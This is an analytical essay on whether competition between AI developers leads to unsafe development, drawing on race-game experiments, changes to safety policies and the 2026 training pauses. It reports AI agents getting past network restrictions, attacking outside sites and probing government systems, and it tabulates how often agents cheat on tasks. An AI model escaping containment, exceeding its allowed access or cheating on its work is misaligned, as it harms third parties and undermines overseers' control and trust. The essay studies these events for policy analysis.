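Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people recruited online and asked each to run a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. Against a Safe rival it earned 2.4 points, compared with 1 for Safe, and against an Unsafe rival it earned 2, compared with 0.6 for Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them.

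The winner, or both players in a tie, then risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. A player who lost the race faced no setback.

These rules strongly reward even a small lead. In a nine-round race with a cap of 60 per cent, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If one player chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins by half a step and can expect about 103 points after allowing for a 7 per cent chance of a setback, while the rival gets fewer than 9. With a cap of 90 per cent, the same move is still worth about 99 points.

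That may explain why the researchers' main prediction failed. They had expected people to play more safely with a cap of 90 per cent than with one of 60, but found practically no difference. Nor did people's willingness to gamble in a separate task predict how they played. People did choose Unsafe more often when the cap was 10 per cent, a condition the researchers added later. (One caption in the paper states the reverse, but the regressions and the discussion support this direction.)

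The finding in the title comes from an exploratory search for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest pattern was that players copied each other. If a player had just chosen Safe, a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds that the player would choose Unsafe next by about 1.8. For someone otherwise equally likely to choose either, the chance of choosing Unsafe would rise from 50 to about 65 per cent.

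The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step ahead cut a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this result is statistically significant in only one of the two fullest regressions, and barely so (p = 0.048). When a player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest instead that leaders were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. In the type of regression the researchers had planned in advance, neither the rival's last move nor the player's position quite reaches significance.

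The rules also gave trailing players a reason to gamble that real developers don't have. Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, so Unsafe moves carried no risk for trailing players unless they caught up. A real developer in fourth place can still cause an accident that may harm other people.

A more basic limitation is that every player had exactly one rival. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they varied the risk but not the competition, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been more careful with no rival or less careful with three.

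### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on the game. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56 per cent for humans. Another small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-nano, chose Unsafe 54 per cent of the time. Changing one sentence of the prompt to describe the company's executive as fond of risk instead of averse to it raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

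The researchers also ran races with more players, but the results are not reliable evidence on market structure. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 per cent of the time with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 per cent. Payoffs and prompts changed with the number of players, so even a steady trend would have been hard to interpret.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. In a separate check, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from another company, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory. The results depend so heavily on the model and the prompt that they neither strengthen nor weaken the human evidence.

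### Narrower gaps and more rivals to copy

Market-share caps and access rules can narrow the gaps between developers and keep weaker ones in the race. If the estimates for human players are right, narrowing a gap mainly changes who takes the risks. For example, suppose two players have just chosen Safe and would each choose Unsafe half the time if they were level. If they were two steps apart, the leader would choose Unsafe about 36 per cent of the time and the trailing player about 64 per cent. Closing that gap would make the trailing player safer and the leader less safe by the same amount.

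That could be a bad trade in AI, because the leader has the most capable system and an accident with it could do the most damage. The trade would be better if the second-place company were the one with poor security or little safety research.

A stronger reason to worry about extra developers is that each developer would see more unsafe choices to copy. If every rival makes an unsafe choice half the time, a developer with one rival sees an unsafe choice in half of all rounds, while a developer with three rivals sees at least one in 88 per cent of rounds. The experiment doesn't show whether people would copy one reckless rival when two others were careful. Players could also see each other's choices, whereas a real developer sees when a rival releases a model but not how much testing it skipped.

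### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

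This is the clearest case of a developer weakening a safety promise and naming competition as the reason. But Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it was responding to competition it expected. It weakened its promise of stronger safeguards later, but its existing safeguards stayed in place, as Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI.

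The change also had causes other than competition. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could build some safeguards alone. One example is the highest standard for protecting model weights set out by the research organisation RAND, which RAND considers "currently not possible". A developer with no rivals would still have had ambiguous tests and imperfect security. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a pause.

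The old promise had also been conditional. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, let it lower its safeguards if a rival had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. OpenAI's April 2025 framework similarly allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change and judges that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Under clauses like these, one careless developer can lower the standard for the others.

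The February policy still contains promises to delay, and these depend directly on the state of the market. Anthropic says it will delay a highly capable model as needed to contain catastrophic risk if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also says it will delay if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own are worse. Policies that keep rivals close make it less likely that Anthropic will ever have a clear lead. Policies that add developers make it less likely that all of them will be careful. If each competitor independently has an 80 per cent chance of meeting the standard, all of them will meet it 51 per cent of the time with three competitors and 33 per cent with five. (Anthropic has since revised the policy three times, most recently in May.)

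Many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many of them now expected the company to make some effort on safety, but nothing that would interfere much with its business plans. Developers' conduct later in the year tested that prediction.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI was the first to slow down. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had "critical" hacking abilities, and it slowed work on the model until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it. In this case, a developer with close rivals kept a written promise even though doing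 so slowed its work.

Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training for two weeks after its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that under OpenAI's new monitoring rules, an automated system must raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff must stop the run if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI also moved its work to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment research while many other projects waited. A developer concerned only with speed would have moved its capability research first.

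The next pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached a public chatbot. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised the alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped that training run. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that on 25 September OpenAI also paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. This wider pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

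OpenAI's pause lasted about six days, roughly an eighth of the seven weeks that the median leading model stays in front. OpenAI says the pause set it back against competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary. But ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public products kept running, so the company lost research time rather than sales, and in late November it was still roughly level with Anthropic.

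Anthropic did not follow OpenAI's example and pause in August. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic argued that its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. On 30 November, however, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and usually the largest stage of building it, by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. The delay also went beyond the promises in Anthropic's February policy, since the company had no clear lead and was not waiting to match a safer competitor.

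Anthropic's delay of a training run may do little to postpone dangerous capabilities. The AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), estimates that it will postpone them by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every 17 days of delay. Much of the gap is probably because Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research. The chips set aside for the training run can also be used for other work in the meantime.

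Anthropic announced two other measures that could matter more. It will not release new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve, which could reduce its sales. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research. This delay directly slows the intelligence feedback loop, though only slightly.

The announced length of a pause is therefore a poor measure of safety investment. Regulators would need to know which work stopped and where the chips and staff went.

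### Comparing developers

In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of AI agents. The company ran each model through 25 scenarios and recorded how often it cheated on its task.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
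| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

xAI's result is weak evidence that falling behind makes developers careless. The company was not among the leaders in late 2026, and its model cheated in half of its runs. But the cheating rates of Google's two models are 55 percentage points apart, nearly the full range of the table, and Google's place in the market can't explain that gap. The models' size, generation and training are more likely causes, and they could also explain xAI's result.

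Cheating rates also measure how models behave, not how much a company spends on safety. OpenAI had the lowest rate in the table but also had two of the year's best-known containment failures. A developer can train a model to do its tasks honestly and still leave a security gap in the network around it.

Spending figures would be better evidence, but the available ones are hard to compare. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power it needs during development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. If that applied to a whole training run, a 60-day run would take 72 days on the same chips, a serious disadvantage against a rival that did no monitoring. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability after its own models broke into outside systems, 北京商报 reports. The first figure measures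 computing power and the second measures staff, and neither shows what share of the company's total resources goes to safety. Both increases also followed accidents, so they are weak evidence of how rivals affect safety spending.

### Rivalry, reputation and outside pressure

Competition can also encourage developers to improve their safeguards. Anthropic hoped its 2023 policy would start a "race to the top", and it says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so. Anthropic has also promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's safeguard that works better than its own and costs no more. OpenAI's low cheating rate may partly reflect customer demand for agents that do the work instead of pretending to.

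These examples mostly involve safeguards that take little effort or that customers notice. Publishing a framework takes far less time away from research than a long pause would. Companies can also copy each other in weakening safeguards. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without matching its new risk reports.

Accidents and public pressure explain OpenAI's pauses better than market structure does. Both pauses followed incidents in which the company's agents got past their restrictions, with no obvious change beforehand in its position relative to rivals. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI announced the September pause hours after it disclosed that other agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal websites. Lawmakers and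 technology experts were already pressing AI companies to slow down, though President Trump told reporters that the country would not be "putting on brakes".

Anthropic's delay is harder to explain, since no incident prompted it. Its leaders may have thought it necessary. They were also campaigning for a common limit on speed and preparing to sell shares to the public, and the delay could have helped with both.

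Rivalry may still have affected how long the pauses lasted. Both developers resumed or planned to resume within weeks, and both argued that the whole industry should face the same limits. They may have been willing to give up a few weeks but afraid to give up a year, or a few weeks may have been enough to fix the problems they had found.

State and European law probably affected AI developers' paperwork more than how fast they worked. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to show how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice. California can fine large developers up to $1 million each time they fail to follow their own published frameworks. At its late-2026 revenue rate, Anthropic earns that much in less than seven minutes. California's law also punishes broken promises without requiring ambitious ones, so a cautious lawyer might advise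 a developer to promise less.

Developers have lost and regained first place every few months since 2024. Researchers could use these changes to check whether developers cut testing after a rival overtakes them, if developers reported when each round of tests began and ended and how many chips and staff they assigned to safety. A government considering a cap or an access rule should start collecting those figures before the policy takes effect so that it has a baseline for comparison.
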